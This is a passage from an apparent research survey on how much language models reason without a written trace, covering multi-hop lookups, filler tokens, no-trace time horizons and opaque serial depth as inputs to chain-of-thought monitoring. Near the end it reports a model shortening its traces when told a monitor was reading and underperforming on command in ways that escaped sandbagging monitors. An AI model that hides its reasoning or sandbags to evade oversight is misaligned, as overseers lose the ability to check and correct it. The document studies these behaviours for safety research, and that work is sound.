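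They succeeded, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops. If each additional hop multiplied the data by ten, for instance, four hops would take a hundred times as much as two. With a trace, the model could look up one fact per step, so every step would be a one-hop question.

The number of layers needed also grew, in proportion to the number of hops, which is faster than the logarithmic growth of pairwise composition. Three data points are too few to establish a growth rate by experiment, but Yao and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation of why depth has to increase. Here a trace helps with both expressivity and learning, because a model with too few layers could not answer in one pass however much data it had.

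Curriculum learning, which puts easier examples before harder ones, reduced the amount of data needed but did not solve the problem. Like the gradual removal of steps, it lets a model build on what it can already do. Unlike a curriculum, a trace also labels the intermediate results within each problem.

### The same architecture with and without a need for a trace

The GPT-2 Small that got 0% on nine-digit multiplication and the one that got 99% had the same number of layers and weights, and both answered without a trace. A tester who had only the first model would have concluded that it needed a trace, which would have been correct for that model but not for the architecture. Opaque serial depth would not have distinguished the two models, because it depends on the design, which they share.

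A model that needs a trace can therefore stop needing it after further training. Developers have a commercial reason to pursue such training, since the model without steps answered nine-digit problems about 11 times as fast as the one that wrote them out. If a safety argument relies on a model being unable to do some task without a trace, the developer would have to repeat the test after any training that shortens traces or teaches the model to answer directly.

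## How much can language models work out without writing anything down?

A developer who wants to repeat such a test needs to measure what a model can do without writing out its steps. Accuracy alone is not enough, because the model may have reached a correct answer by performing the steps one after another inside a forward pass, using a parallel shortcut, recalling the answer from its training data or applying a heuristic. A correct answer shows how many dependent steps fit into a pass only if the model performed them one after another within it.

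### Time horizons without a trace

Ward and colleagues measure what a model can do by its 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for questions that the model gets right half the time. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. They kept the models from writing any reasoning before the answer by tailoring prompts to each benchmark and restricting the output format. The main estimate uses only benchmarks with short answers, since a longer answer gives the model extra forward passes.

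Ward and colleagues rated the difficulty of each question on two scales. The first is the average time a person takes with a calculator, paper and pencil. Some benchmarks came with such times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest, using questions with known times as examples. The second is the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needs, measured as the length of its shortest successful trace in eight attempts. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

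They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the difficulty. This amounts to assuming that the chance of success on a question that takes people time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s),

where h is the time horizon and s determines how steeply success falls as questions get longer. With h = 3 minutes and s = 0.5, for example, a model would answer two thirds of 45-second questions and one third of twelve-minute questions. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and runs.

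Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes and a token horizon of about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. Since 2019, the time horizon has doubled every 373 days (95% interval: 167 to 691 days) and the token horizon every 437 days. For models that may write a trace, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks. Ward and colleagues attribute most progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. If the trend without written reasoning continues, the time horizon will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

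They call these figures a lower bound on hidden reasoning because better prompting or a different mix of questions might raise the scores, and because a model could learn to encode reasoning in harmless-looking output, which would let it use extra forward passes without a readable trace. But some of the questions test factual recall, which can raise the horizon without any reasoning, so the figures are a lower bound on what models can answer without a readable trace, but not necessarily on how much they can reason.

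### Minutes of human time and dependent steps

The time a person takes to answer a question depends on the total amount of work, much of which a transformer can do in parallel. For example, a person might take several minutes to count the 1s in a string of 500 bits, which a transformer can do with one attention layer that averages over all positions. A person who knows the relevant facts needs only seconds to answer a question that chains five of them, but a model may have to look up the facts one after another.

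The token scale has a similar problem because it counts all the tokens o3-mini wrote, which may include checks, repetitions and steps that don't depend on each other. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, a small model learned to multiply without writing out 246 tokens of intermediate steps, and its accuracy fell by one percentage point.

Many benchmark questions also require few steps of any kind. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* examined more than 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that traces help mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, models did almost as well without a trace as with one unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. To measure serial computation, a test has to vary the number of dependent steps while keeping the facts and the type of question the same.

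### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of a single number

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did so well on these benchmarks that the method stopped working properly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports results on 37 of them, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten. The table gives the scores and Astra's horizons on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
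|---|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup (following a chain of links) | 63% | 100% | Too long to estimate |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

The standard fit on the short-answer benchmarks gives Astra a horizon of two and a half hours. But the fitted curve is so flat that it also implies a success rate of about one third on problems that take people 32 hours, which is hard to believe. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would solve none of them. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, well above what the earlier trend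 predicted for 2028.

The estimate assumes that Astra would fail every problem that takes more than two hours. A reader objected that nobody knows this, and that Astra might well solve half of those that take two to four. The assumption has a large effect. The median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on how many benchmarks the researchers imagined and how long the problems were. GPT-5.5's interval is also very wide, from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The raw scores are clearer evidence of progress, since Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and gained 12 percentage points on the median one.

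The large differences between benchmarks make any single horizon hard to interpret. In sudoku and KenKen, one deduction often depends on another, which may be why Astra does poorly on grids that take people only a minute or two. Astra scores perfectly on N-hop lookup with chains of up to ten links, but it may need fewer than ten serial steps to do so. If the prompt lists all the links, a model can follow ten of them in four rounds by combining them in pairs. Activation patching could distinguish this method from following the links one at a time, as it did in the small models that Li, Guo and Andreas studied, but it requires access to the model's internal vectors.

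### Combining two facts

Researchers have studied reasoning without written steps most closely with two-hop questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" To answer by reasoning, the model must first identify John Lennon, the "bridge", and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. A correct answer is weak evidence that the model took both steps, because the song and Yoko Ono often appear in the same texts.

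Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts so that the models could not simply recall the answers. They trained four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the spouses of fictional people and the cities where those spouses were born, with the two kinds of fact in separate documents. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. On the remaining pairs, the models knew the individual facts and could usually combine them in a written trace, but without a trace their accuracy was no better than chance.

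Storing the facts in the wrong order does not seem to explain the failure. A forward pass can use the bridge only if the first fact sits in an earlier layer than the second. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the chains would be in the right order, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second, and this did not help. An extra training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge in a middle layer did not help either.

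They suspect that the model learns the bridge in two unconnected forms. In the first fact, the bridge is an output, which the model represents in a form that produces the right token. In the second, it is an input to another lookup. Writing the bridge down turns the output into an input, because it enters the next forward pass as an ordinary token.

The same models did better under other conditions, and each success has a different interpretation:

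- When both facts were in the same training document, accuracy rose above chance. The model may simply have learned to associate the first person with the city, which would be a form of recall.
- When both facts were in the prompt, untrained on them, Llama 3 8B could also combine them. It did not have to retrieve anything from its weights, so attention could connect the two facts directly.
- When only the first fact was invented, as in "Nadia's favourite programming language is Scala", Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of questions such as who created that language.

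The last result is the strongest evidence of two serial lookups, since no text connects a fictional Nadia with Scala's creator. The model recalled the first facts almost perfectly and the second facts about 65% of the time, so it combined them in roughly a third of the cases where it could recall both. However, training on the invented fact may have tied Nadia to everything the model had learned about Scala, in which case the combining took place during training instead. One could test this by replacing the internal representation of Scala with that of another programming language during the forward pass and checking whether the answer changes to match.

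### Real facts without shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested models on two-hop questions, which ask a model to combine two real facts, and tried to remove any that it could answer without doing so. Their test, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions. To prevent models from recalling an answer directly, they searched 4.8 billion documents and kept a question only if its subject and answer never appeared in the same document. To detect guessing, they also asked each question without its subject and excluded it for any model that still answered correctly. They then measured how often each model answered the remaining questions correctly when it knew both facts.

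| GPT-4o | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without a trace, bridge is a country | 84.5% |
| Without a trace, bridge is a year | 5.7% |
| Without a trace, all questions | 7.6% |
| With a trace, all questions | 92.8% |

The overall trace-free score is low mostly because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge, and only 166 have a country. Both types need exactly two lookups, so the number of serial steps cannot explain the difference between 84.5% on country questions and 5.7% on year questions.

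Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about countries appear together more often in training data. They also found a representation of the bridge in Mistral 7B more often for countries than for years, as one would expect if the model performed the first lookup more reliably for countries. A heuristic might also account for part of the gap. A person's name often hints at a country, even if it does not contain the country's name, but rarely at a year of birth. Questions about people whose names do not suggest their country of birth could show how much this matters.

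Scores were about three times as high on a similar set of questions without these controls. The cleanest evidence comes from OLMo 7B, a small model whose training data are all public. In 110 cases, OLMo learned both facts during training and was probably not guessing. It answered the two-hop question correctly in only 13 of them, and in 12 of those it had learned the individual facts first. Ordinary training can therefore produce the ability to combine facts without writing out the steps, but this model rarely did so.

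### Longer chains

Later models can follow longer chains. Ryan Greenblatt found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 18% of three-hop questions about real facts without writing out its reasoning, and 34% when 300 meaningless counting tokens came before the answer (cited in Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026, *Reading Between the Dots*).

In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 new prompts to exclude memorized answers and compared Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of the prompts form a series in which each question adds one lookup to the one before. For the shortest, a model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and give the element with that atomic number. The second describes Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, the third describes the Danube as the longest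 river through Ulm, and the fourth describes Ulm as Einstein's birthplace.

| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein | 20% | 0% | 20 |

This series is a useful control because all four questions have the same final answer. If Astra had memorized the answer or had a bias towards that element, adding lookups at the start should have made little difference. The decline suggests that the model has to work through the links. But most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model that guessed a typical length would be right about one time in six. The 20% in the last row, four correct answers out of 20, may be no better than guessing. Repeating the series with many different cities and inventors would separate guesses from lookups.

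Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two or three. Subramani estimates that people who know the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra misses, whereas Astra's horizon on competition mathematics is 24 minutes. Subramani thinks looping, the repeated use of the same layers, may explain the improvement because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers.

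### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100 placed between a question and its answer, correspond in practice to the blank tokens in the theory of padding. They should therefore help with parallel work but leave the number of serial steps in a pass unchanged.

Language models from 2023 did not benefit from filler, but many recent models benefit from it without being trained to use it. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models with public weights. The biggest gain came on chains of equations, such as finding 3y − 7 given x = 20 and y = 2x − 5. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of these without filler and 61% with it. This gain is surprising at first because each step depends on the one before.

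To find out what the filler was doing, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the vectors at each layer and position directly into tokens. For the example above, this would reveal the numbers 40, 35, 105 and 98 as the model computes them. Without filler, intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with early ones in lower layers and late ones in higher layers. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but across many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler therefore seems to spread an ordinary single-pass computation over more positions, which fits the theory. The researchers caution that this comparison is only visual and covers one task.

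They also tested whether the answer depends on the contents of the filler positions. For pairs of questions with the same arithmetic but different values of y, they copied the stored vectors at the filler positions from the first question to the second. The first question's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th place among the tokens the model considered for the second. The model gave that answer in only 6% of cases, so the filler positions carry part of the relevant information and other positions carry the rest.

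On questions that require adding two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the two numbers appeared at different filler positions and the sum appeared just before the answer. The lookups can run in parallel, and only the addition depends on both. When DeepSeek V3 got such a question wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

A model may improve with filler without having computed anything in the filler tokens. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 72% to 82% on four-digit multiplication, while Qwen3-235B did not improve. Qwen did benefit from other kinds of filler, and the best kind depended on the task and on how many worked examples came first.

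In one experiment on multiplication without worked examples, Baherwani and colleagues prevented Qwen's filler positions from attending to the question or any other earlier text, and the gain from filler remained. Those positions could not have worked on the question, so the filler must have helped in another way, perhaps by changing how attention spreads over the text. In contrast, filler placed before the question gave no benefit on the tasks Brauer and colleagues used. Researchers therefore need to check a filler gain by blocking attention and copying vectors before counting it as hidden reasoning.

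Baherwani and colleagues also cite Greenblatt's finding that repeating the question can improve answers given without a reasoning trace. Masked attention is a plausible reason, because early words in the first copy of a question cannot draw on later ones, while every word in a second copy can draw on the whole first copy. Like filler, a second copy adds no layers. Comparing a repeated question with filler of the same length could separate this benefit from that of the extra positions.

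Filler between the question and the answer also affects trace-free scores, and therefore the time horizons, even though it contains no reasoning. On competition mathematics, 500 counting tokens raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 77% to 89%. On numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered its score by 14 percentage points.

### Do the limits of small transformers survive pretraining?

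Most of the failures in earlier sections come from small transformers that learned a single task from scratch. Pretraining on large amounts of text might remove these failures. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Born a Transformer* with copying and retrieval tasks, all of which a transformer can express. In retrieval, the model receives a list of symbols followed by one symbol from the list, and has to return that symbol's left or right neighbour. If the symbol occurs several times, the task specifies whether to use the first or the last occurrence.

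Huang and colleagues' theory of length generalization, which relies on C-RASP programs, guarantees generalization for retrieval when the symbol occurs once or the target is its first occurrence, and for copying strings without repeated symbols. But no C-RASP program exists for retrieval at the last occurrence or for copying strings with repetitions. Under this theory, direction should make no difference.

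Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters did not follow this pattern when Veitsman and colleagues gave them a few examples in the prompt. They were consistently better at finding the right-hand neighbour than the left-hand one. They copied strings of up to 50 symbols almost perfectly, even with repetitions, but did poorly on retrieval at the first occurrence, which should be easy according to the theory. As with the tasks of Altabaa and colleagues, the theory poorly predicted what language models do on short inputs.

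C-RASP predicted performance much more accurately once training and test lengths were controlled. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The model remained perfect on all six tasks that have a C-RASP program and lost accuracy on all four that do not. The difference between left and right largely disappeared, so it had come from pretraining, not the architecture.

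The larger models showed the same weakness on longer copying tasks. When they copied about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin-like text, their errors almost always began after a token that had several successors in the passage. Errors would begin there if a model found its place by looking for an earlier occurrence of the last token it wrote. That heuristic works whenever the token is unique, and ordinary text usually provides enough context to resolve the other cases.

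The fine-tuning experiment covers only one model, and only runs that fitted their training data completely. It shows that pretraining does not guarantee success on inputs longer than those seen in training. But large models train on texts thousands of tokens long, and Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether the limit still matters for these models, since it might appear only on inputs much longer than a typical question answered without written reasoning.

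## Can the need for a trace be predicted from depth and training?

Testing whether a model can answer without a trace requires trained weights. A developer designing a new model would like to know before training which tasks it could do without a trace. At that stage, the developer can already calculate how many operations a forward pass performs in sequence.

### What one unit of depth is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined opaque serial depth in March 2026 as the length of the longest chain of operations between two readable points, counted on the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the model. One unit is one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, picking the larger of two, or setting a negative number to zero. Operations that run in parallel together count as one unit. Adding eight numbers takes three units, because a circuit can add four pairs at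 once, then two pairs of the results, then the last pair.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has a depth of at most 11,662 units when it reads 131,072 tokens, its maximum. The length of the text accounts for only 340 of those units. They also wrote a program that analyzes a model's code in seconds, but it gives a looser upper bound of 14,856 because it misses some ways of merging operations. Any circuit that computes the function provides an upper bound, but finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable.

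Redwood Research, which first described its own version of the measure in September 2026, gives a formula for ordinary transformers. For a model with L layers and vectors of d numbers, reading S tokens,

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Most of this comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies by learned matrices at four successive points: to make the queries, keys and values, to combine the results of the heads, and twice in the MLP. Every such multiplication adds up at least d numbers, which takes about log₂ d units. Attention also adds up values from S positions, and the 17 covers the rest, including the attention scores.

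With 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer takes 4 · 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 units, and the whole pass takes 5,160. Doubling the length of the text would add 60 units, doubling the width would add 240, and doubling the number of layers would add 5,160. In practice, depth depends mostly on the number of layers.

The two definitions of depth use different units. Redwood counts any function of two 32-bit values as one unit. Gemma uses 16-bit numbers, two of which fit in a 32-bit value, so one operation can sometimes combine four numbers. Redwood's bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' is 4,490. Redwood suggests that developers who keep their designs secret could still report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

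Neither unit corresponds to a step of reasoning. Following one link in a chain takes at least one attention lookup, and so about one layer, or 86 units in the example. A depth of 5,160 units therefore allows about 60 lookups in a row.

### Loops and latent reasoning

A written token ends an unreadable path, but other designs let these paths run much longer. The table shows those designs applied to the 60-layer example.

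| Design | Longest unreadable path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with a written trace | One forward pass | 5,160 |
| Looped transformer, all layers run twice | Two runs through the layers | 10,320 |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | 1,000 forward passes | 5.16 million |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | Every pass that contributed to the memory | No limit from the design |

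A looped model is as deep as an ordinary model that runs the same number of layers in sequence, so 32 layers run twice are as deep as 64 layers run once. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, explains that reusing layers does not suppress a visible trace. It adds computation before the next token, and the model might then need fewer tokens, but a bigger model might also need fewer.

Unlike extra layers, extra loops may be something a developer can add after training. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) describes Huginn, a research model that could run effectively with 64 loops even though its developers rarely trained it with that many.

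In some looped designs, all loops also share one set of keys and values, so the first loop at one token can read what the last loop wrote at the previous token. An unreadable path can therefore return from the last loop to the first at every token, and its length can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

Carrying a hidden state from token to token does not always add much depth. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, updates its state one token at a time, but these updates can be combined in pairs, as rearrangements of five objects can. A circuit can therefore compute them with extra depth that grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. No such method is known for a general recurrent network, so the bound on its depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

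All these figures depend on which outputs count as readable. Redwood counts outputs that the model first learned to produce from material people can understand, which may include code and images. Outputs don't count if developers added them as a new kind of output, such as invented tokens with no meaning in human language, or changed the model to treat its tokens as a different type of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not affect the count, even if it makes the trace illegible, because Redwood wanted a measure that developers could determine before training, when nobody can know how legible the trace will remain.

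Redwood also considered counting any output of a few bits as readable. That rule would be easier to apply, but it would accept invented tokens. Another option was to require that a model reason equally well after someone rewords its trace, but developers could check this only once the model exists.

### What OpenAI has said about Astra's depth

OpenAI used looping for part of GPT-6 Astra, according to a Fortune article (Kahn, 2026). Pachocki responded on X that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

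This is a ratio to a model whose depth is not public, so it cannot be converted into an absolute depth. It also doesn't compare Astra with the models just before it. Redwood thinks those may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

Ryan Greenblatt objected that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model whose number of loops OpenAI could adjust but had set low for now. He asked whether a little more training would let Astra make good use of more loops. If so, its present depth would be weak evidence of how deep it could soon become.

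### A bound that works in one direction

If even the shallowest circuit for a task is deeper than a forward pass, no setting of the weights lets the model do the task in one pass. Suppose a task applies a function 52 times in a row, each application takes at least 100 units, and the applications can't be combined. The task then takes at least 5,200 units, which is more than the example model has. Repeated cryptographic hashing is a plausible case, since nobody knows a fast way to skip ahead.

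The same reasoning gives a minimum length for the trace. A task that needs 20,000 units takes at least four passes of 5,160 units each, so the model has to write at least three tokens before the answer. A real trace would probably have to be much longer, because a single token can carry only a small part of what a pass has computed.

Applying the bound to a particular task requires knowing that no shallower circuit can compute it. Complexity theorists believe that circuits of limited depth and reasonable size (Redwood allows up to 10^26 operations) can't compute many simple functions, but they generally can't prove this for a given task. So even the prediction that a task needs a trace usually rests on a conjecture.

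A model will not necessarily learn a task that fits within the bound. For example, the two copies of GPT-2 Small that multiplied nine-digit numbers with 0% and 99% accuracy had the same depth. Redwood states that training a model to combine several written steps into one pass does not increase Redwood's measure.

The bound also rules out little. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, asked experts on circuit complexity about arguments of this kind. So far they have agreed that a limit on depth is little use unless it is very low, and Irving considers a limit in the hundreds no real limit. For instance, if the example model tracks five objects by composing rearrangements in pairs, at two layers per round, its 60 layers are enough for about a billion rearrangements, far more than fit into the 131,072 tokens it reads.

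The benefit of added depth also depends on the algorithm. Going from 60 to 120 layers doubles the number of links a model can follow one at a time, but with pairwise composition the same increase would raise the limit from a billion rearrangements to about a billion billion.

### What shortcuts do to a forecast

Comparing the number of steps in a textbook procedure with a model's number of layers is a common but unreliable way to guess whether the model needs a trace. A model that has learned a parallel shortcut, like the two-layer transformers that Liu and colleagues trained on 100 bits of parity, can skip the trace on a task with far more steps than it has layers.

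Brittle shortcuts have the opposite effect. A model that relies on one needs a trace on inputs where the shortcut fails, even though its layers could in theory implement a solution that works there without a trace. Where the shortcut fails depends on the training data, so two models with the same architecture can need a trace at different input lengths.

Tests on typical inputs can easily miss the problem. The imaginary parity network from earlier, which could count only up to 70 ones, is almost never wrong on random 100-bit strings, so a tester might conclude that it never needs a trace. Testing it on 100-bit strings with 80 ones would reveal the failure.

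A model may also fail to write a trace when it needs one. The parity network answers every string, and its output doesn't show which answers are wrong. Language models can also skip a useful trace. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra writes shorter traces than its predecessor and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. In one evaluation, telling it that a monitor was reading could make it shorten them disproportionately. A forecast that a task requires a trace therefore means only that the model won't reliably do the task correctly without one. The model may still try without a trace and fail, leaving a monitor with nothing to read.

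### One forecast worked through

If a parity network has four layers and vectors of 256 numbers, and is trained on random 100-bit strings with a label after every bit, at what input length will it need a trace?

Counting steps against layers gives four bits, if each layer can process one bit. This is clearly wrong, since shallower networks have learned 100.

Opaque serial depth, by contrast, does not by itself limit how long a string the network can handle. For a text of 128 tokens, Redwood's formula gives the network a depth of 4 · (32 + 7 + 17) = 224 units. A circuit can combine bits in pairs, so 100 bits take only seven units. Counting one unit per bit would wrongly put the limit at 224 bits. Each doubling of the string adds one unit to the depth the task requires and four to the depth the network has, so the network always has enough.

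Expressivity theory also finds no limit. A four-layer transformer can compute parity at every length, provided its numerical precision grows slowly with the string.

The best guide to the actual threshold is the training data. Liu and colleagues' models trained on 40 bits lost accuracy sharply on longer strings, which suggests that a network trained on 100 bits would fail soon after 100. If it works like the imaginary network and answers "odd" for every count above 70, its accuracy on random strings follows from the chance of drawing an even count above 70:

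| Length of the string | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9995% |
| 110 | 99.95% |
| 120 | 98.9% |
| 130 | 93% |
| 140 | 78% |
| 150 | 63% |
| 200 | 50% |

The threshold thus depends on the acceptable error rate. A user who wants 99% accuracy needs a trace from about 120 bits, and one who accepts 90% needs it from a little over 130. Real networks may fail on shorter inputs, because Liu and colleagues' models also seemed to have tied counts to positions. A network trained only on final answers might not learn parity at all.

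Whether this network needs a trace also depends on whether a trace would help. The network could not use one without training on written steps. Even with such training, Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers performed close to chance at twice their training length, while Liu and colleagues' transformers stayed accurate when they had a bias towards recent tokens. At 200 bits, a trace in the wrong layout might not help.

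### The case for forecasting from architecture

Developers can calculate depth before training, and it does not depend on prompts or the model's effort. It also separates very different designs. Among open models with a written trace, Redwood found none deeper than 17,000 units, whereas 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would take even a modest model into the millions. Depth changes slowly in ordinary transformers. Redwood estimates that it grows with about the fourth root of the parameters a model uses per token. If training budgets keep growing fivefold a year, depth would then increase by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

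Some statistical evidence also suggests that depth matters below the bound. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that, among open models, the trace-free time horizon doubled with each 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. At that rate, doubling a model's depth would make its horizon about six times as long. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, so a model twice as deep would reach about 19 minutes, within the range of 15 to 40 minutes that researchers consider most likely for Astra.

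The match may well be a coincidence. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.5, and both horizons are very uncertain. Open models with more layers also tend to be larger, which may explain much of the apparent effect of depth. Running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones. The rate also varies by task. Starting from the same time horizons, Joey Yudelson roughly estimates that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors on a set of sabotage tasks would take six to eight times as many layers.

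OpenAI's Pachocki links models' growing ability to answer without verbalized reasoning to better pretraining. Astra has also become much better at controlling what it writes in its trace when told to, following such instructions in 61% of traces of around 1,000 tokens, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause this improvement in control, and found that it correlates with the increase in trace-free ability. The two improvements may share a cause, so the correlation is indirect evidence that training contributed to the trace-free gains too. Running Astra with different numbers of loops on the same questions would be a more direct test.

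The measure can also mislead. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with two long normalizations that take 100 units apiece, so it spends 12,200 units repeatedly rescaling sixteen numbers at a time. Redwood regards this as a flaw in the definition, since such operations use no learned weights and could not carry out dangerous reasoning. Reviewers could exclude them case by case, but less obvious ones would require judgement. Another model, Kimi K3, gets its extra depth from a recurrent form of attention, which Redwood finds somewhat concerning, though less so than the same depth from ordinary layers.

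These errors are small compared with the jump to latent reasoning. Depth is therefore useful as a warning that a new design permits much longer hidden computations, but much less useful for deciding whether a given transformer needs a trace for a given task.

### The case for learnability theory

Many failures occur far below any limit set by depth, and only a theory of training can explain them. The parity network has enough layers for every length, so its threshold comes entirely from what it learned. Such theories also suggest what might change a threshold, such as labels for intermediate states or a different mix of training lengths. A developer who knows the task and the data can apply them before training.

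Such predictions are already informative for small transformers trained on one task. C-RASP, the language of counting programs, correctly predicted 16 of 19 outcomes in Altabaa and colleagues' first test. Parity has no C-RASP program, which would correctly indicate that the network trained on 100 bits may fail on longer strings.

But C-RASP would not give the 120-bit threshold, which came from combining an assumed mechanism, a counter that stops at 70, with the distribution of counts. For a real network, someone would first have to discover the mechanism, usually by training the network and examining it. The general theorems about length generalization cannot replace this step because they show only that some sufficient training length exists.

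Prediction is harder still for language models. Their developers train them on trillions of tokens, so a forecaster would have to know how often a task appears in the data, at what lengths, and with which intermediate results written out. For language models answering without a trace, predictions based on C-RASP were worse than simply labeling every task hard. A new training method can also overturn a forecast that was correct for the old one, as gradually removing the written steps did for multiplication. Anyone forecasting from learnability therefore has to specify the training procedure, and the forecast no longer applies once the developer changes it.

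### The case for measuring the trained model

A direct test captures the effects of the data, the training procedure, and any shortcut the model learned, all of which the other methods leave out. Testing showed how much Astra could do without a trace. OpenAI found that the set of such tasks had "greatly expanded" compared with earlier models, and results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, suggest that the time horizon may have grown about tenfold. No one would have expected a change of that size from Pachocki's statement about depth.

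However, tests come too late to influence the choice of design, and their results depend on how testers get the model to answer. According to Redwood, a model asked only for an immediate answer may score too low because it doesn't try hard enough or deliberately underperforms. Fine-tuning it first on many similar questions may make the score too high by teaching it new abilities. New architectures could make it even less clear which methods are fair.

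When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on evaluations, the model seemed able to do so in ways that escaped monitors built to detect deliberate underperformance. This gives no reason to think that Astra underperformed in the trace-free tests, but it means that a low score alone can't establish that a capable model needs a trace. A high score is more reliable, since a model can't fake a correct answer that it has no way of knowing or guessing.

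Limited access is another obstacle. OpenAI does not plan to let users turn Astra's reasoning off completely, so outside researchers have to ask the model to answer immediately and then check that it used no reasoning tokens.

Testers can reduce some of these problems by varying the inputs and the method of elicitation. For parity, they could vary the number of 1s as well as the input length. For a language model, they could report one score from prompting alone and another after fine-tuning. If the model fails both times, there is much stronger evidence that it needs a trace. If it succeeds only after fine-tuning, the architecture can do the task without a trace, and a later training run could remove the model's need for one.
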